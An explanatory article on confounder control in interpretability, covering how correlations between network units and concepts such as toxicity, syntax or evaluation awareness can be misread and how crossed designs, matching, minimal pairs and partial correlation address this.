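# Confounder control and the interpretation of correlations between neural network units and human concepts

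## What it means for a unit to be associated with a concept

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. One common method is to pick a single number, record its value on many inputs and compare the values with labels people have given the same inputs. If the number is high on insulting comments and low on civil ones, researchers may report that the network contains a "toxicity neuron". That report can be wrong, because insulting comments may also be about politics more often or use more capital letters. Confounder control is a family of methods for finding out whether the number follows the insults or one of these other properties.

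### Units, activations and labels

A unit is any single number inside a network that researchers study on its own. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the term for any function that turns the network's input into one number. This includes neurons and channels of an image network, which are groups of neurons that apply the same filter across the image. It also includes projections on a direction, which are weighted sums of many neurons' values, and features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's values as a sum of a few features out of many. A unit's activation is its value on a particular input.

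Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a unit has an activation at each token. Researchers who have one label per text therefore need one activation per text. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) uses the highest activation over all tokens of a sentence. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the maximum, because it is less affected than a total by the length of the text and how often a cue recurs.

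A concept is a property of inputs that people can name and label, such as toxicity, past tense or the presence of a bicycle. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept more formally as a hidden variable in the process that produces a text, and allows it to depend on other such variables in any way. The labels can come from an annotated dataset, human raters, another model's judgement or the prompt used to generate the input. A score then compares the labels with the unit's activations on the same inputs.

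### Three measures of association

A unit is associated with a concept if its activation has any statistical relation to the concept's label. Three measures of association are common in this literature, and four comments can illustrate them. Two civil comments (label 0) give activations of 1 and 3, and two toxic comments (label 1) give activations of 3 and 5.

The Pearson correlation is the covariance of activation and label divided by the product of their standard deviations:

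r = cov(A, C) / (sd(A) × sd(C))

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. For the four comments it is 0.71.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept has a higher activation than a randomly chosen input without it, with ties counting as half. Chance level is 0.5, and a perfect unit scores 1. The four comments form four toxic–civil pairs. The toxic comment has the higher activation in three pairs and ties in the other, so the AUC is 3.5 / 4, or 0.88. Suau and colleagues computed the AUC of every neuron they considered, treating each as a toxicity classifier, on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from a collection of Wikipedia comments. They preferred AUC partly because chance level stays at 0.5 however unequal the two groups are.

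Cohen's d is the difference between the two group means divided by the pooled standard deviation, which is a weighted average of the spread within each group:

d = (mean with concept − mean without) / pooled sd

The means here are 4 and 2 and the pooled standard deviation is 1.41, so d is also 1.41. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Ma and colleagues computed d for each sparse autoencoder feature, comparing texts with and without step-by-step reasoning, and kept the 100 features with the highest d as candidate "reasoning features". One of their further checks used AUC and gave consistent results.

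These measures react differently to rare concepts. If the spread within each group stays the same, a unit with d = 1 correlates with the label at about 0.45 when half of the inputs contain the concept, but at only about 0.10 when one in a hundred does. AUC and d would be the same in both cases. That stability can also make a metric less sensitive to labeling errors, as Oikarinen and colleagues found when they compared 18 metrics. They took a correct set of labels and doubled the number of positives by adding wrong ones at random, which should lower the score of a sound metric. Correlation fell noticeably for over 99% of units, but AUC did so for only 59%. When they instead deleted half of the correct positive labels, correlation again fell for 99% of units, while the difference in mean activation (Cohen's d without the division) fell for 60%. They traced most of these failures to rare concepts.

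This result supports reporting correlation alongside the other measures, particularly for sparse autoencoder features, which activate rarely. It does not help with confounders, because the labels were added and deleted at random, whereas a confounder is systematic. A unit that follows a confounder can score well on all of these measures.

### Why a high score is ambiguous

In a given network, the input text determines a unit's activation, unless the computation includes randomness. Toxicity, topic, length and vocabulary are all properties of that text, and it is impossible to tell from a single activation which of them produced that value.

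A causal diagram can show this, with C for toxicity, Z for political topic and A for the unit's activation. Arrows run from C and Z to the text, because both influence the writer's choice of words. Another arrow runs from the text to A. No arrow runs directly from C to A, so toxicity can affect the unit only through the words. A dashed line joins C and Z because they tend to occur together for reasons outside the diagram. For example, heated subjects may attract insults, or the people who compiled the dataset may have taken their toxic examples from political forums.

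*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) uses this diagram for images, with a classifier's output in place of A. *LIBERTy* (2026) uses the same structure for text, and *Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) uses it for clinical notes, with dashed lines between symptoms to mark possible hidden common causes.

Now suppose that the unit responds only to words that reveal the topic, not to insults. Toxic comments will still produce higher activations on average, because more of them are political, and the unit will score as associated with toxicity. A property that tends to occur with the concept, like Z, is a correlate. A correlate that also drives the unit's activation is a confounder, and it produces all or part of the association between unit and concept. Comment length might correlate with toxicity, but it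 is not a confounder if the unit does not respond to length.

Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the error in a case where they knew the right answer. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar did not change its output. TCAV, an established method that scores concepts by correlation, still gave colour the maximum importance of 1.0. It gave colour an importance of zero on a dataset with balanced colours, so the bias in the images was enough to produce the wrong explanation.

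Text contains many potential confounders. For example, written-out reasoning differs from a direct answer both in its logic and in how often it contains words such as "wait" and "but". Ma and colleagues point out that a feature that detects little more than the word "wait" can have a high d for reasoning.

Comparing a unit's scores on many concepts narrows down which concept it represents but does not settle the question. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) examines a network that makes predictions from tables of data, in this case the records of emergency patients. It scores each neuron against a list of diagnoses and computes the neuron's selectivity, the share of its total association that belongs to one diagnosis. One neuron had a selectivity of 0.62 for transport accidents, compared with a maximum of 0.73 for any neuron. Yet among accident cases, its activation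 was most closely related to recent hospital stays, oxygen saturation and the urgency rating at admission. A neuron that followed the severity of a patient's condition might show much the same pattern, but selectivity accounts only for concepts on the list, and severity was not on it.

### How epidemiologists use the word

Epidemiologists, who supplied much of the vocabulary, use "confounder" in a slightly different sense. They study how an exposure, such as a drug, affects an outcome, such as a disease. Ikram (2019), in *The disjunctive cause criterion by VanderWeele*, defines a confounder simply as a common cause of the two. Age is a confounder if older people are both more likely to take the drug and more likely to fall ill. The longer definition in *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk* also excludes any variable on the pathway from exposure to outcome. *Causal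 inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that confounding corresponds to a back-door path in a causal diagram, which is a route between exposure and outcome that remains after deleting every arrow leading out of the exposure.

The two usages often agree if the concept is treated as the exposure and the activation as the outcome. For example, if heated subjects lead to both politics and insults, a back-door path runs from toxicity through topic and text to the activation. The usages disagree when the concept itself causes the correlate. If quarrels tend to drift into politics, topic lies on the pathway from toxicity to activation. An epidemiologist would then not call topic a confounder, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect they want to measure. Someone who asks whether the unit tracks insults still has to rule topic out, whether or not the quarrel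 led to the politics.

The usage here is closer to that of *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018), which defines a confound as a variable that is not of primary interest, correlates with the target and is encoded in the data. Its main example is predicting a person's gender from a brain scan. Men have about 15% more intracranial volume than women on average, so a prediction may succeed because of overall brain size and reveal nothing about local structure. Which variable counts as a confounder depends on the research question. For a researcher looking for a political-topic unit, toxicity is the confounder.

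A unit's activation depends only on the input text and the network's weights, whereas a patient's illness can have causes that no medical record mentions. Every confounder is therefore somewhere in the text, even if nobody has a label for it. Researchers can't control for confounders by holding the entire text fixed, because the activation would then not vary, so they have to decide which properties to hold fixed and which to let vary.

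### A worked example: toxicity and political topic

The following numbers are invented, and later sections reuse them. For each comment in a large set, A is a unit's activation, C is the toxicity label and Z is a label for political topic.

| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Activation and toxicity (AC) | 0.50 |
| Activation and topic (AZ) | 0.70 |
| Toxicity and topic (CZ) | 0.60 |

Seen alone, the 0.50 between activation and toxicity looks like good evidence for a toxicity unit. To see how much of it topic could produce, rescale all three variables to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the correlation of two variables is simply the average of their product. A unit that follows topic alone then obeys a linear model:

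A = 0.70 × Z + E

E stands for everything else that moves the unit, and the model assumes that E is unrelated to both topic and toxicity. Multiplying both sides by C and averaging over the comments gives

AC = 0.70 × CZ + 0 = 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42

A unit that does not respond to toxicity would thus correlate with it at 0.42, only 0.08 below the observed 0.50. A later section explains how partial correlation turns this gap into a measure. The reverse hypothesis fits the data much worse, since a unit that followed toxicity alone would correlate with topic at 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30, far below the observed 0.70.

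The figure of 0.42 depends on the assumption that E is uncorrelated with toxicity. Suppose the unit responds mainly to comments about immigration, and these attract more insults than other political comments do. The label Z does not distinguish between political subjects, so this difference ends up in E, which then correlates with toxicity. The unit's correlation with toxicity could then reach 0.50 even if the unit does not respond to insults at all. The figure of 0.42 holds for a unit whose activation varies linearly with topic as Z measures it.

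### Prediction, distinctness and use

Saying that a unit "encodes toxicity" can mean that the unit's activation predicts toxicity, that the unit tracks toxicity as a distinct feature, or that the network uses the unit for toxicity. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that a unit predicts the concept, and the association measures above test this directly. The unit in the example passes, but so would a unit that responded only to topic. Prediction is enough for some purposes. For example, a moderator who only wants a simple warning signal may not care what the unit responds to, as long as new comments resemble the old ones.

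A unit tracks a concept as a distinct feature if it still follows the concept when the known correlates are held fixed, on inputs other than those that led researchers to the unit. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate this from prediction with the example of a brain response to ripe apples. If the red apples in an experiment are ripe and the green ones are not, a response to colour carries information about ripeness. They define sensitivity as

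I(s; r) / H(s)

where H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature s, and I(s; r) is the amount of it that knowing the response r removes. A response to colour scores well on this. Conditional sensitivity is the same ratio with another feature n held fixed:

I(s; r | n) / H(s | n)

Among green apples alone, a unit that responds only to colour can't distinguish ripe apples from unripe ones, so its conditional sensitivity to ripeness is zero. Pohl and colleagues also test for invariance, which means that colour doesn't affect the response among apples of equal ripeness. A unit can pass the sensitivity test but fail the invariance test. For example, it might respond to both toxicity and topic, which is a weaker finding than a unit that responds to toxicity alone.

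A network uses a unit for a concept if later computations draw on the unit's value when they produce behaviour that depends on the concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the step from decodable information to information in use as a separate inference. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states as a formal proposition that a property can be readable from a network's internal values even though changing the property never changes the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches between decodability and use in both directions in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, the values at the objects' positions revealed the count accurately, but replacing them with values from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, similar replacements flipped the answer,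 although the count was hard to read from the values there.

Evidence that a network uses a unit requires an intervention such as ablation, in which researchers hold the unit at a constant value and measure how the output changes. Even a clear effect does not establish distinctness. For example, a network that learned from its training data to flag political comments as toxic would rely on a unit that tracks topic, so ablating that unit would change its toxicity classifications. Suau and colleagues damped the neurons with high AUC scores, which made several language models produce less toxic text. This is evidence that the neurons contribute to toxic output, but they could track either toxicity itself or something toxic text usually contains, such as profanity.

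## Choosing inputs that separate a concept from its correlates

Toxicity and political topic both affect a unit through the text, so the simplest way to separate their effects is to use texts in which the two are uncorrelated. Researchers can collect inputs for every combination of concept and correlate, select existing inputs so that the correlate is equally common with and without the concept, or write pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept. They do this before measuring any activations, and unlike with the linear model above, they don't have to assume that activation rises in proportion to the correlate.

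### Crossing the concept with the correlate

In a crossed design, every combination of concept and correlate contributes a fixed number of inputs, usually the same number. Suppose a collection of 400 comments is half toxic and half political, and that toxicity and topic correlate at 0.60, as in the worked example. The collection then breaks down like this:

| | Political | Not political |
|---|---|---|
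| Toxic | 160 | 40 |
| Civil | 40 | 160 |

Suppose a unit's activation is 3 on every political comment and 1 on every other comment. Its average is 2.6 on toxic comments and 1.4 on civil ones, so it looks like a toxicity unit. With 100 comments in each cell, both averages are 2 and the association disappears. In the formula from the worked example, crossing sets CZ to 0, so a unit that follows only topic correlates with toxicity at 0.70 × 0 = 0.

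The four cell averages are also more informative than a single correlation. A unit that tracks toxicity alone has a high average in both toxic cells, while a unit that responds to the combination of toxicity and politics is high only on comments that are both toxic and political. Both units would correlate with toxicity overall, so that correlation alone would not show which kind of unit it is.

Crossing controls for topic only as far as the topic label captures it, so the immigration unit from the worked example could still be mistaken for a toxicity unit. The design also does not control for comment length or any other property missing from the table.

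Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested probes for "evaluation awareness", a language model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and chat messages. Benchmark questions have a rigid format, such as four lettered options, so a probe could succeed by relying on the format. Devbunova therefore used a crossed design, varying purpose and format independently, and recorded how often each probe labelled a prompt "evaluation". The probes used activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model.

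| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | Ordinary use | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe, trained only on ordinary benchmark questions and user messages, tracked format almost perfectly and did not track purpose. The probe trained on all four groups classified nearly every prompt correctly, but this is weaker evidence that it tracks purpose. All of the ordinary-use prompts came from one collection of user messages and none of the test prompts did, so the probe could have learned that collection's typical topics. Also, one group of test prompts consists of opening lines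 of dialogues, which are barely tests, and Devbunova calls that group an approximation.

### Syntactic depth and grammatical number in an LSTM

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues varied a concept and a correlate independently to find single units for grammar in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019). An LSTM, a type of network common in language modelling before transformers replaced it, reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps information in memory cells. The one they studied had 1,300 units in two layers and had learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia text.

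One of their concepts was syntactic depth, roughly the number of phrases still open at a given word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", depth rises from 1 at "Ten" to 6 at "teachers" and falls to 2 at "are". Depth tends to grow with a word's position in the sentence, so a unit that only counted words would correlate with depth.

To break the link between a word's position and its syntactic depth, Lakretz and colleagues generated 300 random sentences of each length from 2 to 25 words, then sampled words evenly from all combinations of positions 7 to 12 and depths 3 to 8. The final set had 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences, or about 112 words for each of the 36 combinations. The range probably starts at the seventh word because a word as early as the second can hardly be six phrases deep. In this set, a unit that counts words has about the same average activation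 at every depth.

They trained a linear regression to predict depth from the activations of all units. On held-out data it explained 85% of the variance in depth, and including word frequency in the regression made almost no difference. A small group of units had weights more than three standard deviations from the mean, which the researchers called syntax units. Regression weights are hard to interpret when units are correlated, so the researchers also ablated the whole group and tested whether the network still chose the right verb form. On four sets of sentences with a noun between subject and verb, ablating the group reduced accuracy significantly more than ablating random groups of the same size. On a fifth set, the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

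Unit 1150 had the clearest pattern. Its activation rose between the subject and the main verb and dropped abruptly afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between. This suggests that the unit tracks whether the main verb is still to come. Such a unit would also correlate with depth, because depth often builds up before the main verb and falls when the verb arrives, as in the sentence about the cousins. Sampling evenly ruled out word-counting but did not separate depth from whether the main verb was still to come. Lakretz and colleagues found this more exact description by plotting the unit's activation word by word for several types of sentence.

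They also looked for units that store the grammatical number of the subject, which the network needs in order to choose between "greets" and "greet". The subject's number correlates with the number of the noun closest to the verb, so the researchers varied the two numbers independently in sentences such as "the boy near the car greets the guy", with 600 sentences for each combination. They drew the words from the same small pools and kept the sentence structure fixed, so vocabulary and position could not explain a difference between the conditions. Then they set each unit to zero in turn and measured how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Two units had an unusually large effect. A dash in the table marks a drop in accuracy of less than 10%.

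| Subject | Noun in between | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 99.2% | – | – |
| Singular | Plural | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| Plural | Singular | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| Plural | Plural | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. When the two nouns differed in number, removing the relevant unit reduced accuracy to about chance.

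Crossing the numbers of the two nouns mattered because the network also had at least ten units that encoded the number of the most recent noun. These units are indistinguishable from subject-number units when both nouns are singular or both are plural. When the nouns differed in number, the units' activations switched at the second noun. At that point, a classifier that had learned the subject's number from every unit except 776 and 988 fell to an AUC near zero, meaning it was consistently wrong. Classifiers that used only 776 or only 988 remained accurate.

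The network's weights supported this account. Unit 1150 had exceptionally strong connections to both number units, positive to the gates that preserve a stored value and negative to the gates that admit a new one. High activation in unit 1150 thus helps keep the subject's number in memory until the verb. This role fits the description of the unit better than a general measure of depth would. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, later found a similarly sparse mechanism for number and gender in an Italian network but did not search for syntax units there.

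### Part-of-speech neurons in Llama 3

Later studies of much larger networks do not always use stricter inputs. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons in the language model Llama 3 that help to predict whether the next word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They took opening fragments of sentences from the British National Corpus and had another language model complete each one ten times. They kept a fragment only if the next word had the same part of speech in all ten completions and in the original. The final set had 2,000 fragments each for nouns and verbs, 500 for adjectives and 300 for adverbs.

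On half of these fragments, they found the neurons that most often contributed strongly to the prediction for each part of speech. They then used a chi-squared test to remove neurons whose counts did not differ significantly from the overall mix of the four classes. Comparing against this mix accounts for the unequal class sizes. On the other half, they trained classifiers to predict the next word's part of speech based on which selected neurons contributed strongly, and accuracy averaged 84% across layers. Disabling all 5,228 selected neurons, about 1.1% of the total, changed the part of speech of the predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% for random neurons.

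This is good evidence that the neurons influence the choice of word, but they may not track part of speech. Saki Norouzi and colleagues do not report balancing word identity, position or frequency. When a fragment makes the next part of speech predictable, its last word may well be the reason. After "She was about to", for example, the next word is almost certainly a verb, so a neuron that responds to "to" could be mistaken for a verb neuron. Keeping only the predictable fragments probably made such cues more common. Other neurons might promote a few frequent verbs, such as "be", without affecting rarer ones. Ablating either kind of neuron could change the part of speech of the output.

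The number experiments of Lakretz and colleagues separated word identity and position from the concept, and their depth experiment controlled for position and frequency. A similar test for Llama 3 could compare "She was about to" with "She was addicted to". Both fragments have four words and end in "to", but a noun usually follows the second. Researchers could also select neurons using one set of nouns and verbs and test them on another to identify neurons that promote only particular words.

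### Matching existing inputs

Researchers can still use ordinary text if they match it on the correlate, discarding inputs until the correlate has the same distribution with and without the concept. From the 400 comments above, they would keep 40 from each cell, because the two smaller cells contain only 40 each. Toxicity and topic would then be unrelated, as in a crossed design, but the researchers would have discarded 240 comments.

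Matching is convenient for correlates with many possible values, such as length. Devbunova's user messages had a median length of 113 characters, compared with 248 for the benchmark questions. Devbunova sorted the prompts into 30 length bands and drew as many user messages as benchmark questions from each band, which produced two groups of 1,076 prompts with similar lengths. Length therefore can't explain how the standard probe distinguished these groups. Devbunova did not match lengths in the rest of the design, where the rewritten messages were slightly longer and the dialogue lines were shorter.

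Neuroscientists face the same problem when animals move freely. In *Testing for context-dependent changes in neural encoding in naturalistic experiments*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) examined whether neurons in a mouse's prefrontal cortex encode location differently during a task than during free exploration. Because the mouse decides how much time it spends in each part of the maze, the researchers subsampled the recordings until each of three maze sections was equally common in both conditions. They also trained separate classifiers for forward and backward movement, because direction might affect the neurons too. Stratifying this way holds a confounder fixed within each group. For the toxicity unit, this would mean measuring its association with toxicity separately among political comments and among other comments.

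Balancing a dataset on the concept alone does not separate the concept from its correlates. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes for chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. For every yes-or-no concept, they used equal numbers of positions with and without it. Guessing therefore scores 50%, which makes accuracy easy to interpret, but the correlates remain. The 400 comments are balanced the same way, with 200 toxic and 200 civil ones, and toxicity still correlates with topic at 0.60.

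### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that are identical except for the concept, such as "the boys greet the guy" and "the boys greets the guy". Any difference in activation must come from the edit. Minimal pairs therefore control for every correlate that the edit does not alter, including those nobody has thought of. Any other properties that change with the edited words remain confounded with the concept.

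Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used this method on seven language models, with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units whose activation magnitude differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Selections made separately from two halves of the pairs overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. Ablating the selected units reduced accuracy on unseen pairs by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. The drop ranged from 0.76% in one model to 20.91% in another.

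To check for units that were merely erratic or responded to the sentence templates, they took only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random. The units selected from the two halves of the data overlapped by 1.03%, about what chance would produce. But this check can't detect units that respond to surprise, because an ungrammatical sentence also contains an unexpected word.

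In a control closer to this problem, the researchers replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentences grammatical. The units most sensitive to these swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax, since the units for different kinds of agreement overlap slightly more, at 15% to 23%. But agreement units overlap with those for other grammatical phenomena by only 6% to 8%, which is less than their overlap with the swap-sensitive units. Some agreement units may therefore respond to a change of wording or to an implausible sentence, whether or not the sentence is grammatical.

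Producing the same contrast with different edits can rule out some of these explanations. "These cats" becomes ungrammatical if either the noun changes ("these cat") or the determiner does ("this cats"). Two of the 67 phenomena differ in just this way, and the units selected for them overlapped by 86%, so most of these units do not depend on which word changes.

Many concepts can't be isolated by an edit as small as changing a verb ending. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presents the same task once as a user's request and once as a test, with similar style, length and topic. According to the paper, the direction is unlikely to capture unrelated features. But the test versions can mention a benchmark or test explicitly, and a direction that tracked such words would separate the pairs just as well. Pairs in which the test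 version only implies a test would help to show whether the direction tracks the concept or the words.

Edits can also introduce new differences, especially when a language model makes them. Some of Devbunova's rewritten prompts accidentally contained answers. The standard probe labelled 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites "evaluation" with these answers included. After Devbunova removed them, the figure rose to 94–95%, so the answers had obscured much of the effect of format.

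### Concepts that resist separation

Sometimes it is impossible to change a concept without changing anything else. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from an attacking piece. Moving the queen to safety would make "the queen can be captured" false, but it would also make "the king is in check" true. Blocking or removing the attacker would avoid the check but change other things, such as material or how freely the pieces can move.

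These two concepts occur separately in other positions, so a crossed design could still include both. A full crossed design is impossible when one concept implies another. Every checkmate is also a check, so researchers can compare checkmates with ordinary checks, but they cannot observe how a unit responds to checkmate without check.

Testing on new positions does not rule out a confounder. McGrath and colleagues point out that a held-out test set only confirms that the confounder still predicts the concept. They also consider altering the network's activations instead of the position, but warn that this might push the network into states far from its usual ones and make its later computations incoherent.

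Even when a concept can be separated from its correlates, the resulting inputs may be unusual. Toxic comments on non-political subjects make up 10% of the 400 comments but 25% of the crossed set, and constructed sentences about boys near cars are not typical of Wikipedia. A unit might behave differently on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones, so it is useful to test it on both. The results can also differ for other reasons. When Lakretz and colleagues used sentences from a natural corpus, ablating unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but ablating unit 988 had no similar effect. They attribute the difference to the mixture of sentence types in the corpus, which obscured a role that the constructed sentences had made clear.

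Crossing and matching also control only the correlates that researchers have thought of. Devbunova's standard probe was trained on prompts of matched length and still relied on format. Each correlate added to the design multiplies the number of cells, which quickly becomes impractical. A concept and ten yes-or-no correlates have 2,048 combinations. If Lakretz and colleagues had also divided their words into five frequency bands, the average cell would have shrunk from 112 words to 22. They instead measured word frequency and accounted for it in the regression.

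## Adjusting for a measured confounder

Researchers often can't redesign their inputs. Brain scans come from whichever patients joined a study, and comment archives contain whatever people wrote. If the confounder is labeled, researchers can still separate it from the concept mathematically, either by subtracting whatever the confounder predicts or by weighting the inputs so that it no longer predicts the concept.

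Researchers often adjust for text length because it is easy to measure and many units correlate with it to some degree. *SPARTA* (2025) gives an extreme example from SONAR, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Across 790 texts, one of these numbers had a correlation of −0.956 with sentence length, compared with an average absolute correlation of 0.20 for 100 randomly chosen numbers. If insults were more common in short comments, the length-correlated number would look like a toxicity unit.

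### Partial correlation

In the worked example, a unit that followed only political topic would correlate with toxicity at 0.42, and the observed correlation is 0.50. Partial correlation rescales this gap of 0.08 so that it runs from −1 to 1 like any other correlation:

partial correlation = (AC − AZ × CZ) / √((1 − AZ²) × (1 − CZ²))

= (0.50 − 0.70 × 0.60) / √(0.51 × 0.64) = 0.08 / 0.57 ≈ 0.14

The numbers under the square root are the shares of variance that topic does not explain, 51% for the activation and 64% for the toxicity label.

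The same result comes from a procedure with three steps:

1. Regress activation on topic and keep the residual, the part that topic does not predict. With standardised variables, this is A − 0.70 × Z.
2. Regress the toxicity label on topic and keep that residual too, which is C − 0.60 × Z.
3. Correlate the two residuals.

Multiplying the residuals and averaging over all comments gives 0.50 − 0.42 − 0.42 + 0.42 = 0.08. The residuals have variances of 0.51 and 0.64, so their correlation is again 0.14.

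With toxicity held fixed instead, the unit's correlation with topic is (0.70 − 0.30) / √(0.75 × 0.64), or about 0.58. The unit is therefore much better described as a topic unit than as a toxicity unit, although the raw correlations of 0.70 and 0.50 were fairly close.

The remaining correlation of 0.14 may be more than noise. If it were calculated from 400 comments, a rough 95% interval would run from 0.04 to 0.23. The correlation could reflect a weak response to insults or to a part of the topic that the label misses, such as immigration.

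Many researchers instead run a single regression that predicts activation from toxicity and topic together. In the example, the standardised coefficients are 0.08 / 0.64 = 0.125 for toxicity and 0.625 for topic. The coefficient for toxicity is zero exactly when the partial correlation is zero, so the two methods test the same hypothesis. Both can also adjust for several confounders at once.

### Ranks and categories

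A few very high activations can dominate an ordinary correlation. The rank version avoids this by replacing every value with its position in the sorted list before the three steps above. Putting Spearman correlations, which are correlations of ranks, into the formula gives the same answer. Ranking also makes some choices of scale irrelevant, such as whether length is the word count or the logarithm of the word count, because both put the comments in the same order.

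Some confounders, such as a comment's topic, are categories with no order. If the topics are politics, sport and health, researchers can give every topic but one an indicator variable, which is 1 for comments on that topic and 0 otherwise. Regressing activation on these indicators predicts the average activation for each topic, so the residual is a comment's activation minus its topic's average. Subtracting each topic's average toxicity from the toxicity labels likewise removes any difference in average toxicity between topics.

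In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) used indicators to study steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They tried to predict how well a vector would work from properties of the activations used to build it. The calculation is the same as for correlations between a unit and a concept, although each observation here was a combination of a dataset and a layer. The table shows Pearson correlations with steering success for the language model Qwen 3 14B.

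| Property | No adjustment | Layer held fixed | Dataset held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the distance between two groups of activations with their spread, predicted success almost equally well in each case. Holding layer fixed removed the association between success and intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the activations differ. Holding dataset fixed strengthened that association. Adjusting for a confounder can therefore raise or lower a correlation, so an adjusted correlation is hard to interpret without knowing which confounders were included.

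### Published correlations before and after adjustment

*The First Token Knows* (2026) reports both numbers for a score that a language model's confidence in the first token of an answer provides. The score is meant to flag false answers, but it might simply follow answer length. Wrong answers tend to be longer and to come with lower confidence, so correctness could produce a correlation between length and the score. The paper therefore removed the linear effect of correctness from both. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, this eliminated most of the correlation:

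| Model | Score and length | With correctness held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Mistral | −0.13 | −0.03 |

On TriviaQA, another question set, a correlation of about −0.18 remained for both models. Length itself may therefore affect the score on some questions. The score describes the network's output, whereas most claims about concepts concern its internal units.

In *GeoSAE*, Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a network that processes brain scans, then used partial correlation to look for individual features related to Alzheimer's disease. Age is a serious confounder because it changes the brain and raises the risk of the disease, so a feature that tracks only normal ageing would correlate with the diagnosis.

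For each of 161 active features, researchers computed rank correlations with sex, diagnosis, a risk gene and several other illnesses, holding age fixed. They then labelled each feature with the category of its strongest significant correlation. This gave 7 features related to Alzheimer's disease, compared with none when age was not held fixed.

Controlling for age produced more disease features because each feature was labelled with the variable it correlated with most strongly. Before adjustment, every feature correlated more strongly with age than with diagnosis, so none was labelled as a disease feature. After adjustment, age was no longer a candidate, and diagnosis had the strongest correlation for 7 features. The counts do not measure how much any feature's correlation with diagnosis changed.

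Nerrise and colleagues obtained better evidence by recomputing the age-adjusted correlations with diagnosis in a second group of patients, in Australia. Across features, these correlations agreed closely with the original ones (r = 0.89). The associations are therefore stable, but associations produced by other confounders could be just as stable. For example, 11 to 29 features per layer were associated with scanner manufacturer, and adjusting for age does not remove that association.

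### Units that respond above a threshold

Regressing on a graded confounder assumes a straight-line relation. Many units don't behave that way. Sparse autoencoder features, for example, are zero on most inputs. Consider 300 invented comments with three levels of political content and a unit that responds only to comments that are entirely political:

| Political content | Comments | Toxic comments | Activation |
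|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Some | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Entirely political | 100 | 80 | 1 |

The unit does not respond to toxicity, because its activation is the same for toxic and civil comments at each level of the confounder. Its activation still correlates with toxicity at 0.58, and a partial correlation of 0.33 remains after linear adjustment for the confounder. The regression line rises by the same amount from each level to the next, so it overestimates activation in the middle group and underestimates it in the other two. The regression line for toxicity is wrong in the same directions, so the two sets of residuals correlate.

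Ranking does not help because the three groups are equally large, so their ranks are also evenly spaced and the partial correlation is still 0.33. Treating the levels as separate categories solves the problem, because subtracting the unit's average activation at each level leaves nothing of its activation.

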